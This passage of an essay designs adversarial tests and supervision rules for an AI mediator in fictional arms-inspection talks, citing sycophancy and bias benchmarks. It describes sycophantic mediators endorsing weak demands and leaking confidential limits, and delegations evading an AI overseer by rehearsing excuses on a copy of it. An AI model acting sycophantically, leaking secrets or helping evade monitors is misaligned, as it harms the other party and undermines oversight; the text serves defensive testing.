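A low score on one kind of sycophancy is also weak evidence of a low score on the others. *PARROT* (2025) cites a benchmark with separate tests for behaviors such as taking the user's side and mirroring the user's views, and models' results on these tests correlated only weakly (below 0.3). The question format can change scores too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed models' measured safety by 5 to 20 points.

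Many tests also stop too soon. In *FIGS*, a simulated user reacted to the model's replies over five exchanges, and 94% of the sycophantic passages that the judge cited came after the first reply. Asking the same question several times does not show whether a model will give in to pressure. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), models acting as judges kept their verdicts when asked again neutrally but often reversed them when challenged, especially by someone who claimed authority.

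### How to run the test

The designers first invent disputes whose facts they control. Each dispute has a full record, plus each side's account and private limit. For the inspection talks, they would decide how many plants Belmark has and how often satellites would spot a hidden missile, then pick Belmark's limit at random from the whole numbers 4 to 19, so that nobody can work it out from the story. A panel that has read the whole record decides which demands are weak. Published cases can supply plots, but the designers should change the names and numbers, because the model may have learned how the real cases ended.

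The testers, who can be people or AI agents, then play one of the delegations. They need a reason to win, such as a payment each time they get the mediator to endorse a weak demand in words they could publish, and another for guessing the other side's limit. They also need a fixed number of attempts, for example 400 practice queries on a copy of the mediator and five official sessions. Repeating the test with more attempts shows how much protection the mediator offers against an opponent with more resources.

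Testers must be free to change tactics and combine them. Hwang and colleagues found that combining several persuasive techniques raised the marks for flawed solutions more than single techniques did, so a test that tries each separately will understate the danger. In *FIGS*, three different simulated users produced similar rates of sycophancy, but all of them followed a written plan, whereas a paid tester would abandon a plan that wasn't working.

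Only results on new disputes should count towards the score. Otherwise, the score could reflect wordings that worked by luck or exploited an oddity of one dispute. But a real delegation can rehearse on its own dispute, so making testers reuse old wordings unchanged would be too easy on the mediator. Testers should get a new allowance of practice sessions for each new dispute, and only the official sessions should count.

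Finally, some testers should play honest delegations that want help, because a mediator that refuses every request would otherwise pass. Training or instructing a mediator to resist pressure can make it less helpful to such users. *FIGS* reports that telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first reduced its sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4% of conversations. However, the model then failed to respond properly to users' feelings, circumstances or choices in 41.8% of the conversations that tested this, up from 5.5%. A mediator that behaved this way might withstand Astria's pressure but still drive both delegations away.

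### Measuring the framing gain

Each dispute produces two verdicts, one on the joint brief and one on the tester's own query. Suppose that, across 200 disputes, the tester's query moves the verdict towards the tester in 52, moves it away in 16 and makes no difference in 132. The framing gain is then (52 − 16)/200, or 18 percentage points.

If b verdicts move towards the tester and c move away in n disputes, the standard error of the gain is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here it is 3.9 points, so the 95% margin is about 8 points and the true gain is probably between 10 and 26 points. If wording made no difference, the 68 changed verdicts would split about evenly, and the chance of 52 or more favouring the tester would be less than one in 10,000.

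Some of this gain may not come from the tester's tactics. To check, an editor who doesn't know which side the tester is on rewrites each joint brief without changing its meaning. Suppose this rewording moves 30 verdicts towards the tester and 18 away, perhaps because the shorter text makes any demand look simpler. Rewording alone then produces a gain of 6 points, which leaves 12 for the tester's tactics. But the 6-point figure has its own margin of error of about 7 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the remaining 12 is about 10, so the tactics could account for anything from 2 to 22 points. Halving that margin would take about 800 disputes.

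The calculation also assumes 200 separate disputes. If the designers wrote only 20 and made ten versions of each, verdicts on versions of the same dispute would tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the margin on the original 18 points would grow from 8 to about 15.

The net figure can understate the danger from a delegation that rehearses on a copy of the mediator. In the 16 disputes where the tester's query backfired, such a delegation might have noticed this in rehearsal and used the plain wording instead. If it had caught all 16, its gain would have been 52/200, or 26 points. The results should therefore list the moves in each direction as well as the difference.

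### Counting quotable endorsements

The test should also record the share of weak cases in which the tester obtains a quotable endorsement, even from an otherwise balanced answer. The judge in *FIGS* similarly looks for the strongest sentence the user could paste or act on, and later caveats do not cancel it. For a mediator, the tester could choose an excerpt of up to 25 words and show it to people who know nothing else about the session. If most of them think the mediator supports the demand, the excerpt counts as an endorsement.

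If testers succeed in 30 of 100 weak cases, the success rate is 30%, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The number of sessions has to appear next to the success rate, because a tester with more sessions can discard more refusals.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage can be measured by how much questioning the mediator improves the tester's guess of Belmark's limit. This is better than searching the transcripts for the limit, which would miss hints and revealing refusals. If the limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 4 to 19, then without more information the tester's best guess is 11 or 12, which will be wrong by 4 inspections on average. If the average error after questioning the mediator is 1.5, the leakage is 2.5 inspections.

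The tester may also have learned something from the public record, so a second group should question a mediator that has never seen Belmark's file. Only the amount by which the first group improves more than the second counts as leakage. The jersey dispute that Hale and Gratch studied could be adapted for this test. The mediators in that experiment could see the preferences each side had entered. In the adapted version, one side could question the mediator privately and then guess the other's priorities.

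A mediator that leaks nothing in testing may still leak often enough for a party to exploit. Suppose 300 independent probes produce no leaks. If the true leak rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a leak rate of up to about 1%. At a 1% rate, a delegation that asked 100 independent questions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one leak.

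A delegation that searches for a weakness is more likely to find one than random testing is, because it can use each answer to choose its next question. If one wording in a thousand reliably gets the mediator to reveal a party's confidential limit, 300 random probes have a 74% chance of missing it, but a tester who follows up a promising hint may find it quickly. If skilled testers find nothing, the parties can conclude only that those testers failed with the budget they had.

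### Separating bias from ordinary inconsistency

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template for the controls. The study gave seven open-weight models hypothetical violations of international law, such as the bombing of an apartment building, in two versions that differed only in which side was the aggressor and which the victim. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity or defend one side. A judge model then scored how much the two answers differed on five aspects, including loaded language and the assignment of blame, for a total from 0 (equal treatment) to 15.

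Of the 5,600 pairs of prompts, 4,200 involved countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other 1,400 were controls, with either countries that had no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, or invented countries. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

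The researchers also measured how much the answers differed when the countries stayed the same and only the opening line changed, from "Consider the following scenario" to "Please consider the following scenario". The table shows average scores for the same set of questions.

| Countries | Opening line reworded | Countries swapped | Added by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict or tension | 2.54 | 3.78 | 1.24 |
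| Fictional or uncontested | 2.25 | 2.82 | 0.57 |

About two-thirds of the apparent bias between countries in conflict or tension was therefore ordinary inconsistency. Anyone who swapped Astria and Belmark and counted every difference as favouritism would greatly overstate the bias.

Bias about the countries could have affected the judge's scores, so Abboud and colleagues had it score 1,050 pairs again with the identities hidden. Scores fell by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for invented ones, so the judge's knowledge of the countries had little effect on the totals. It had more effect on which country the judge rated as favoured. Among pairs with a clear direction, the judge rated South Korea as favoured over North Korea 84% of the time with the names shown and 65% with them hidden.

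When the researchers tried to hide the countries' identities by replacing only the names, a second judge model could still pick out both countries from a list in about 45% of the pairs from conflicts or tensions. Also removing capitals, leaders and characteristic places cut this to about 10%. Recognising two countries is easier than working out which of them wrote a brief, but a mediator's designers should expect a similar problem.

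Some unequal treatment came from the models' knowledge of the world. In 14.2% of pairs from conflicts or tensions, Qwen3.5-397B disputed the scenario for only one of the two countries. In one case, it objected that Yemen's forces could not drop a 2,000-pound bomb. The facts in a mediation test should therefore be equally plausible for both parties, which is easier with invented states.

In a separate test, stating the user's nationality shifted answers slightly towards the user's country on balance, but the shift was statistically significant for only one of the seven models. *Poli-Bias* shows how to separate bias from noise, but it used only fixed prompts, so it doesn't show how much a determined delegation could gain.

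### What mediator benchmarks measure

Researchers have built several benchmarks for AI mediators, mostly to test whether the mediators help parties agree. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations based on six Harvard training exercises and measured the change in consensus, how quickly the mediator responded when consensus fell, and how well its remarks addressed the parties' difficulties. In the hardest setting, where parties held firm positions and put their own interests first, consensus rose by 6.8% with no mediator, 7.0% with a basic one and 10.7% with one based on theories of mediation.

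*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, which simulates 330 Chinese civil disputes. It measures how often the parties accept a solution, how satisfied they are, how much they agree and how likely they are to go to court. The parties accepted a solution in 82% of cases by default, but in 29% when one party was competitive and 11% when all were.

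*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight mediators on disputes that simulated parties had failed to settle in three attempts without a mediator. The best mediator closed about a third of the remaining gap to full agreement. Average gains were smaller in international disputes (22%) than in commercial transactions (41%). Competitive parties again caused some of the largest drops.

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew on 972 published cases and added a measure of how far each party's attitude shifts during the dialogue. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) scored how well models judged and steered online quarrels.

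None of these benchmarks appears to include a party acting in bad faith. A competitive party refuses to give ground, but it doesn't rehearse on a copy of the mediator, give the mediator a false limit or collect quotations for the press. The five stages of AgentMediation include no private sessions. In *SoCRATES*, the mediator never sees either side's private position, so it can't leak one.

Consensus scores could even reward the behaviour a manipulation test should catch. If the mediator let Astria know that Belmark would accept 12 inspections, the two might settle sooner and the consensus score would rise, but Belmark would have lost the chance to settle for 10. AgentMediation produced a milder version of this problem. When every party was accommodating, 97% of cases ended in acceptance and consensus was higher than in the default setup, but the parties were slightly less satisfied. Chen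 and colleagues interpret this as superficial agreement.

Researchers could adapt these benchmarks by giving one simulated party private sessions with the mediator and a reward for exploiting it. They could then compare the other party's terms with those it gets from an honest opponent. They could also use the existing consensus scores to check whether a safeguard, such as uniform refusals, makes the mediator less useful.

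### Who should run the tests

The mediator's developer knows the system best but has a commercial interest in a good test result. The delegations have the strongest motive to find weaknesses, but also a reason not to report them. If Astria's testers discover a wording that is worth 30 points, Astria loses that advantage by reporting it.

An outside team that both parties accept should therefore run the main test and be paid for each successful attack it reports. Teams from both delegations can also take part, but if they report no successful attacks, the parties should not treat that as evidence that the mediator is safe.

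If two outside teams looked for attacks separately, their results would give some idea of how many remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 attacks, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15/10, or 30. The teams have found 25 different attacks between them, which suggests that about five remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy attacks.

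Rival states can trust the result without trusting each other. Before the test, they can agree on the measures, budgets and pass mark. Each can write half of the disputes and deposit a digital fingerprint of them, so that neither can change its half after seeing how the mediator performs. The disputes should all be fictional so that nobody reveals a real negotiating position. Abboud and colleagues fixed the exact version of every model and kept fingerprinted records of all answers and judgements. With records like these, each state could recheck the scores and repeat a random sample of sessions itself.

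Results will vary when the test is repeated. Rerunning *FIGS* changed sycophancy rates by 3 to 5 points, so a difference of that size does not show that anyone cheated. The pass mark should also allow for uncertainty. If the parties will tolerate a framing gain of 10 points, a measured gain of 8 points with a margin of error of 8 points should not pass, because the true gain could be 16.

The grading must also be acceptable to both sides. In *Poli-Bias*, two human graders agreed with each other more closely than the main judge model agreed with them, even on randomly chosen pairs. Each state could appoint people to grade a sample of sessions without knowing which delegation the tester was playing. The parties could then use an automated judge for the rest only if it agreed well with both groups of graders.

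### What to repeat after an update

A change to the mediator's instructions can matter as much as a new model, so both require a new test. The accuracy prompt in *FIGS* changed Gemini's failure rate by 57 points. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that the robustness of judge models under attack depended heavily on both the prompt template and the choice of model. Changes to filters, memory or the documents the mediator can search also call for retesting.

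Replaying every attack that worked before takes little effort and shows whether the update has reopened old weaknesses. It cannot find new ones, and developers may have fixed the recorded wordings without fixing the underlying problem. Testers therefore need a new practice budget, new disputes and newly chosen secret limits. The 300 clean probes of the old version are not reliable evidence about the new one. Testers also need to repeat the sessions with honest users, in case the update has made the mediator unhelpful.

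If the judge model has also changed, the new judge should regrade the old transcripts before anyone compares the results. In *Poli-Bias*, the second judge scored answers about countries in conflict or tension an average of 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than the first judge did, a difference as large as the widest gap between those countries and the controls. A new judge could therefore make an unchanged mediator look much worse.

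Testing takes time, so the parties should keep one version of the mediator throughout a round of talks and update it between rounds. This is easier with published weights, since a company that hosts a model may change or withdraw it. But a weakness found during a round can still be exploited until the next update unless the parties suspend the affected function.

### Whether to publish successful attacks

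Publishing a successful attack helps the designers of other mediators and lets outsiders check that a fix works. It also reveals the attack to delegations that would not have found it themselves. The added danger is small when the mediator runs on a public model, because a government can discover most attacks by rehearsing against that model. The danger is larger when nobody can query the mediator outside the talks, or when the attack works on nearly every model and has no known fix.

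An attack does the most harm when only one party knows about it, so the testers should tell both delegations and the developer at the same time. They can immediately publish the type of attack and how often it worked, but hold back the exact wording until the developer has fixed the problem or the talks have ended. A deadline would prevent the developer from using an unfinished fix to justify keeping the wording secret permanently.

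The disputes used to score the mediator should stay secret, because if developers can train it on them, a good score may show only that it has learned those cases. *FIGS* published its 500 scenarios but asked others not to train on the judge's scores, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge instead of becoming less sycophantic. Two states negotiating a treaty should not rely on such a request, and can write new disputes for each test.

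## Rules the parties agree on and supervision during the talks

No test finds every weakness, so Astria and Belmark also need rules on how their delegations may use the mediator, and a way to notice when someone breaks them. Existing guidance helps only partly, because it mostly concerns human mediators who use AI. *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* (Singapore Mediation Centre, Singapore Academy of Law and Microsoft, 2026) tells mediators to frame requests with neutral verbs such as "summarise" and "compare", and to keep a record of significant prompts. They should not ask a model to argue for a party, or to decide who is more credible, who is legally stronger or what settlement is fair. The guide also suggests that mediators consider whether they would be comfortable explaining to both parties exactly what they typed, and why.

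When the mediator is a model, a party with a stake in the outcome writes the queries. Astria would fail this test every time it worded a query for its own benefit, but a delegation has no professional duty to pass it. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) do cover parties and their lawyers, and include a sample statement for disclosing AI use. Both sides in the inspection talks already know that AI is being used, but they need rules about how each may use it.

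### Clauses to settle before the first session

The parties are free to write such rules. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution let them set their own terms on confidentiality. An agreement between Astria and Belmark might include these clauses:

1. In a private session, a delegation may ask the mediator to explain, translate, draft, list options or point out weaknesses in the delegation's own proposals. It may not ask whether a proposal is reasonable, which party is right or what the other party has said in private.
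2. Each delegation may put two hypothetical offers to the mediator in each round of talks. Its members, advisers and software share this allowance.
3. The operator keeps a signed record of every session and deletes it 90 days after the talks end. The delegation that held the session may read the record and attach corrections. The other delegation may not read it.
4. The overseer may open a record after a complaint, or if the record falls in a random sample of one session in four.
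5. A complaint must name the clause and give evidence from outside the sealed records. Within five days, the overseer answers "breach", "no breach" or "not proven", and discloses nothing else.
6. If a party quotes or describes a private session without the other's written consent, the overseer publishes this sentence within 24 hours: "This answer came from a session in which only one party was heard."
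7. After a breach, the overseer may move the question to a joint session, if the delegation that asked it agrees, or suspend that delegation's private sessions for up to 14 days. Only the two governments can end the talks.

The third clause follows Slaw's *AI in Mediation. the Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a column for Canadian lawyers, which advises participants to agree on what any transcript is for, who can access it, how it will be stored and corrected, and how long it will be kept.

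The fifth clause requires outside evidence for complaints because Belmark could otherwise use them to find out from the overseer what Astria had asked. For example, Belmark might allege that Astria had asked about fewer than 10 inspections, in breach of its allowance. If the overseer found a "breach", Belmark would learn that Astria was considering fewer than 10.

None of these clauses covers rehearsal on a copy of the mediator, because neither party could check whether the other had kept a promise not to rehearse.

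### Who may read the records

The parties have three main options.

| Arrangement | What it deters | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each delegation can read the other's sessions | Slanted queries, edited quotations and probing for the other side's limit | Neither side can confide its limit to the mediator |
| Records stay sealed unless someone complains | Edited quotations, which the other side sees in the press | A small loss of candour |
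| An overseer reads everything | All of these, if the overseer recognises them | A larger loss of candour, staff time, false alarms, and a person who knows both limits |

Full visibility suits questions on the merits, which belong in a joint brief. For everything else, it defeats the purpose of a private session, since Astria could read that Belmark can accept 12. Sealed records keep much more confidential, but they deter only breaches that the victim can see. If Astria quietly works out Belmark's limit, Belmark won't know to complain.

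The random sample in the fourth clause is meant to fill this gap. With the gains and losses in the earlier example, a 23% chance of being caught is enough to deter exaggeration. If the same figures applied to a slanted session, opening one record in four would be just enough, provided the overseer recognised every breach. An overseer who recognised only half of them would have to open 46% of the records. Probing is easier to catch when it takes several sessions. If Astria spreads its questions over four sessions and the overseer opens one record in four, there is a 68% chance that the overseer opens at least one of those sessions' records.

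### What inspection does to candour

Parties may stop confiding in the mediator if they know someone else can read the session. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates, and 13 of them used caucuses. One, called Mae in the study, explained that a caucus spares people from making an admission in front of someone they don't trust.

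The closest experiment on being watched comes from health care. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had people talk to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Of the 154 people in the analysis, half believed that the interviewer was automated, and half believed that a person in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. Those who believed in the human operator reported being more afraid to disclose things about themselves and trying harder to make a good impression. Whether a human was really in control made no difference to either. Belmark's candour may likewise depend on what it believes the overseer reads, even if that belief is wrong.

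Gratch and colleagues also describe a survey method in which people write down an answer and seal it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than when the interviewer hears them, even though they know someone will read the answer later. This suggests that sealed records would reduce candour less than live supervision would. But patients mostly fear embarrassment, whereas Belmark's negotiators fear that Astria will learn their limit, so they would worry a lot about a leak even if they don't mind what a trusted overseer thinks of them.

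Delegations that hide their limits out of caution can fail to reach a treaty, just as delegations that exaggerate can.

The order of topics may help delegations feel comfortable with a mediator that remembers what they say. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared a chatbot that said it would forget each conversation with one that said it would remember. People whose first session was about loneliness felt more comfortable with the forgetful one, but when the first session was about hobbies, the difference in comfort was not significant. The delegations could therefore spend their first sessions on translation and drafting before they discuss limits. The researchers logged what people typed to both chatbots, including the one that said it would forget. A mediator should not promise to forget unless it will,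 because a delegation that found out would probably never confide in it again.

The overseer could also read a masked record, in which software replaces numbers with the differences between them. A run of questions would appear as "*n*, then *n* + 1, then *n* + 2", so the overseer could see that someone was searching for a limit without seeing the limit itself. The masking fails if a delegation puts its limit into words, such as "half of what Astria first asked for".

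### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

An overseer would look first for repeated rewording of one question, because that is how a delegation finds a favourable answer. But careful users also reword their questions. Slaw's column recommends varying prompts and comparing the outputs, and *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* recommends refining a prompt over several attempts. The changes between versions are a better clue. Astria is probably trying to improve the answer if it adds a fact each time, but it is probably trying to sway the mediator if the facts stay the same while "we think" becomes "our cabinet has settled on".

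Runs of hypothetical offers are the second sign. The limit of two makes undisguised runs easy to spot, so the overseer would mainly look for disguised ones, such as questions about how Belmark's newspapers would receive 13 inspections, then 12, then 11. An honest delegation may ask similar questions because its ministers want to know how each option would be received, but it usually varies several terms together, for example fewer inspections in return for shorter notice. A delegation searching for the other side's limit tends to change only one number.

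The overseer would also notice requests for quotable verdicts, such as "Answer in one sentence, without caveats: is 12 reasonable?" The first clause forbids this question, but a delegation can still ask for something similar, such as a one-line summary of the strongest case for 12. It may want the summary for a press officer or for a busy minister.

A mediator should not try to catch a snooping delegation by giving it a false limit and seeing whether its next offer matches. Indisputably's *ABA Issues Formal Opinion* (2025) reports that, under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 518, lawyers acting as mediators may not deceive anyone about the parties' bottom lines or anything else.

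### How often a warning would be wrong

Honest delegations show the same signs, so many warnings will be false. Suppose each delegation holds 100 private sessions in a round of talks. Belmark is honest throughout, and Astria is manipulative in 10 of its sessions. Software flags 80% of manipulative sessions and 10% of honest ones.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Astria, manipulative | 10 | 8 |
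| Astria, honest | 90 | 9 |
| Belmark, honest | 100 | 10 |

Only 8 of the 27 warnings (30%) are correct. If just two of the 200 sessions were manipulative, about 7% would be correct.

Human review raises the share of warnings that are correct. If the reviewer confirms 80% of the correct warnings and rejects 80% of the false ones, about 6.4 correct and 3.8 false warnings remain, so 63% of those remaining are correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because the reviewer sees the same ambiguous evidence that caused the software's errors.

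Counting warnings over the whole round is more reliable. An honest delegation would receive 10 on average, and Astria 17. If the overseer investigated any delegation with 16 or more, they would investigate an honest one about 4% of the time and Astria about 68%. These percentages assume that honest sessions trigger warnings independently, which might not hold if, for example, a delegation's lawyer rewords every question. The testers who played honest delegations before the talks can supply a realistic false-alarm rate. Even with that rate, a delegation that knows the threshold can stay just below it.

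### What mediators say about bad faith

Human mediators also face these difficulties. In the interviews by Garcia Ayala and colleagues, a business mediator, Noah, described lawyers who came to posture rather than to reach an agreement. He could not remove them or openly question their motives without damaging trust, so he concentrated on the chief executive and the finance chief and tried to keep the lawyers in the background. Several other mediators had also met obstructive lawyers. In the inspection talks, the equivalent would be to speak privately with Astria's foreign minister, who may want a treaty more than the delegation does.

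Another mediator, Ivy, thought a half-hour session with a couple had gone well until the husband wrote to her that his wife was verbally abusive and that they could not do this together. Ivy said she would not have noticed otherwise. If a mediator who was present can miss this, an overseer who reads only a transcript may miss it too.

Garcia Ayala and colleagues doubt that software would do better. One agent they imagined but did not build would chart each party's position to show where a deal might lie. If a lawyer makes an extreme demand to obstruct the talks, the demand is charted as a sincere position and the gap between the parties looks wider than it is. If the mediator removes the demand from the chart, the mediator appears to be taking sides.

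Sophie, a divorce mediator, was more hopeful. She imagined mediators reading the transcripts of AI-led sessions and being called in "only if there's an issue". The false-alarm figures suggest that they would often be called in unnecessarily.

### Responses short of ending the talks

The more likely a warning is to be correct, the stronger the response should be. Let *B* be the benefit of acting against a real manipulation, and *C* the harm of acting against an honest delegation. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of manipulation is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). This threshold is 9% for a mild response whose harm is one-tenth of its benefit, and 83% for a severe response whose harm is five times its benefit. In the example, a single warning is correct 30% of the time, so it justifies only the mild response.

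The mildest response is to restate the question neutrally. *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* gives the example of replacing "Company A's wrongful delay" with "Whether the completion date was extended". If Astria asks whether 12 inspections is the least a responsible government could accept after Belmark's concealment, the mediator can instead explain how the number of inspections affects the chance of finding a hidden missile. Restating a question accuses nobody, so software can do it automatically, and nobody has to decide first whether a party broke the rules.

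The mediator can also move the question to a joint session, where it has no single user to please. The question came from a private session, so the mediator needs Astria's consent to move it, and Astria must be free to withdraw it instead. The joint version should also leave out Astria's number. Lina, another mediator interviewed, described a case in which an AI suggested a figure that anchored the negotiation and stalled it.

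A misused quotation needs a public correction, but under the *Model Standards*, mediators should not tell outsiders how the parties acted. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) advises them to minimize public criticism and be frank in private. The fixed sentence in the sixth clause is consistent with both documents, because the parties have agreed to it in advance and it describes the session without blaming anyone. It will probably reach fewer people than Astria's headline did, so Belmark still needs the right of reply described earlier.

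Suspending private access is the most severe of these responses. If only Astria loses it, Belmark gains an advantage and the overseer seems to have taken sides. If both lose it, Belmark is punished for Astria's breach, and a party that dislikes private sessions can end them by breaking a rule. As a compromise, the suspended delegation could talk privately to a human mediator, with whom it cannot rehearse.

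The *Model Standards* require mediators to withdraw if they cannot be impartial, and the United Nations advises them to hand over to someone else. A sycophantic model is unlikely to detect its own partiality, so the overseer should decide whether to replace it. The parties could agree, for example, that a human takes over if the model's verdicts start to change when the parties' labels are swapped.

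### What two states can enforce

No court can compel Astria to obey these clauses, and Astria can withdraw its consent to mediation at any time. The United Nations holds that the parties' political will determines whether mediation succeeds. It allows mediators to pause or withdraw if the parties negotiate in bad faith or others manipulate the process, but mediators must weigh this against the value of keeping the parties in the talks.

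Penalties are most dependable when they need no cooperation from the offender. The operator can switch off Astria's private sessions, and the overseer can publish the correction. Both penalties work only if neither state controls the operator or the overseer.

Retaliation can also deter a breach if the states expect to keep negotiating. In the midpoint example, a party gains about 2.3 points by exaggerating while the other is candid, but each loses 1.3 points in every later round if both then stop being candid. If every breach is detected, Astria gains nothing overall by cheating as long as it expects at least 1.8 more rounds, which means at least a 64% chance after each round that another will follow. If only half of breaches are detected, that chance must be at least 78%. Retaliation should not be permanent, because if the overseer wrongly accuses an honest delegation in even 4% of rounds,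 a false accusation will eventually end the cooperation although nobody cheated. The seventh clause therefore limits suspensions to 14 days.

Other states can add some pressure. The United Nations suggests using the influence of the parties' backers to bring the parties back into a process. An ally that helped pay for the talks may care whether Astria misused them.

### When the overseer becomes the target

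An overseer who reads everything knows that Astria would accept 8 inspections and Belmark 12. The mediator's restricted answers and refusals can't protect that information once a person knows it. Both sides' intelligence services would have reason to bribe, threaten or hack the overseer. Ordinary friendliness toward one side can also do damage. Caleb told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about mediating between Central American and Armenian students at a school. A junior mediator who shared a language with the Central American students chatted with them in slang and became emotionally involved, and the Armenian students withdrew.

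Using a second model as overseer removes the risk of bribery but reintroduces the risk of sycophancy. A delegation could begin each session with "We are rewording this only so that our minister understands it", and test on a copy of the model which explanation best prevents a warning. It could also slant its complaints as it slants its queries. The screening model should therefore see complaints with the parties' labels hidden, and a human should make the findings.

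The *Model Standards* forbid fees that depend on whether the parties settle, and the same rule should apply to the overseer and the operator. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that an agent priced per agreement may favour whoever can decide fastest.

The parties can also divide the work between two overseers, one reading only Astria's sessions and the other only Belmark's. Each can spot rewording and runs of offers, but neither knows both parties' limits, so bribing one of them reveals much less. The overseer reading Astria's sessions couldn't tell whether the mediator's hints to Astria were accurate, because that requires Belmark's file. After a complaint, a third person could compare the two files and would learn both limits, but only in the few cases that needed a comparison.
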